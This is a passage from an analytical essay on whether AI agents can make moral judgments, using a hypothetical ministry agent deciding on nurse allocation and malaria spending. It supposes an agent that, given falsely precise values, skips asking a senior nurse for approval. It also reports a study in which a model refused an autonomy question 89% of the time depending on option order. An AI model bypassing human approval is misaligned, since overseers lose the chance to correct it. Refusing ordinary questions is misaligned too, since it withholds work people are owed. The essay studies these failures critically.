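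In the nursing choice, both approaches might lead an agent to tell the ministry about the broken promise and ask what to do, but for different reasons. One agent would be concerned about the patients, and the other about whether the ministry would have wanted its earlier promise to count.

Both companies use fixed rules where errors would be very serious or where people would try to persuade the model to give way, and neither claims to reserve such rules for the codifiable parts of morality. The health ministry could reason the same way and forbid the agent to end any dying patient's care without a person's approval. This rule would sometimes cause a pointless delay, but the ministry might accept that to avoid one terrible mistake.

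### The argument about autonomous weapons

Some philosophers think that no machine should make decisions of this kind. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the case about weapons that select and attack targets without human control, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One of their arguments goes roughly as follows:

1. No list of rules can capture human moral judgment.
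2. Such judgment therefore requires some further ability, such as moral imagination or seeing a fact as a moral consideration.
3. Robots cannot, even in principle, have these abilities.
4. So robots cannot replicate human moral judgment, and it is morally problematic to deploy them in order to do so.

If the argument works for a drone deciding whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a shepherd, it also seems to work for the budget agent deciding whether to move the nurses. A bad decision about nurses may cause fewer deaths, but the argument's premises don't depend on whether anyone dies.

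One reply is that engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until a network responds well to examples, not by writing a moral code for it to follow. Nobody could read a list of moral rules off the resulting network. People's inability to write such a list therefore doesn't show that a network can't make the right decisions.

This reply answers an argument from the rulebook claim, since a network might reproduce the correct moral verdicts even if no set of rules a person could learn fits them all. It would fail against the algorithm claim, because a trained network is itself an algorithm, but the finite table of cases described earlier gives good reason to reject that claim. Even if a perfect algorithm is possible, a particular network may not be one, so the ministry would still have to test its agent on cases the agent had not seen.

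Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could also insist on the third premise and say that a network only imitates moral perception. They have a separate argument for that case, in which they imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and welcomes a just war as a chance to kill its members, though he attacks only legitimate targets. His acts may match a good soldier's, but something is wrong with them because he does not act for the right reasons. They think a machine cannot act for the right reasons either, even if its decisions are as good as ours or better.

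The reply about networks does not answer this argument, which is about whether the agent acts for reasons, not whether it chooses accurately. Consequentialists will be largely unmoved by the argument, since a patient who gets good care is no worse off if the agent that arranged it had no reasons. Someone who thinks the dying are owed another person's concern may want the senior nurse to decide even if the agent would choose just as well.

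### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose the designer mistakes the nursing choice for a problem of ignorance and tells the agent to estimate how decent each option is. The agent scores moving the nurses at 0.62 and leaving them at 0.58, so the ministry moves them. These scores look like the malaria estimates, but no later event could show that 0.62 was too high, and a slightly different prompt might have reversed the ranking.

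Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes how organisations can come to rely on such answers. When a problem is too hard for people to notice the tool's mistakes, they trust it too much, check it less, and then use it for more decisions. Pilditch wrote that there was no positive evidence that AI systems reason better than people under uncertainty. The forecasting results of 2026 have weakened that claim for short-range questions. They may also make the trap worse, because an agent that predicts next year's malaria cases well will seem trustworthy about the nurses too.

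False precision also removes the agent's reason to ask for help. Suppose the designer replaces the possible values of 10 and −8 with their average and tells the agent that moving the nurses is worth exactly 1. The senior nurse is right 90% of the time, so she will block the move half the time. The agent calculates that asking her would reduce the expected value from 1 to 0.5, so it goes ahead without her, when asking would actually have raised the expected value to 4.1.

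The opposite mistake is to treat the malaria choice as a matter for judgment. The designer tells the agent to consider everything and choose wisely, although the ministry wanted only to prevent the most deaths. The order in which an official lists the options might then affect the result. Mikaelson and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between two levels of autonomy for an AI system. It refused to answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt, and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

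Suppose ten provinces use the agent with the same budget and the same evidence about malaria, and it chooses spraying in the four where spraying was listed first on the form. In each of those four provinces, the choice prevents 100 fewer deaths in expectation. With a written rule, an auditor could have compared the agent's choice with the figures and found the mistake in minutes. Without one, the auditor has no standard for checking the thoughtful explanation the agent can offer for each decision.
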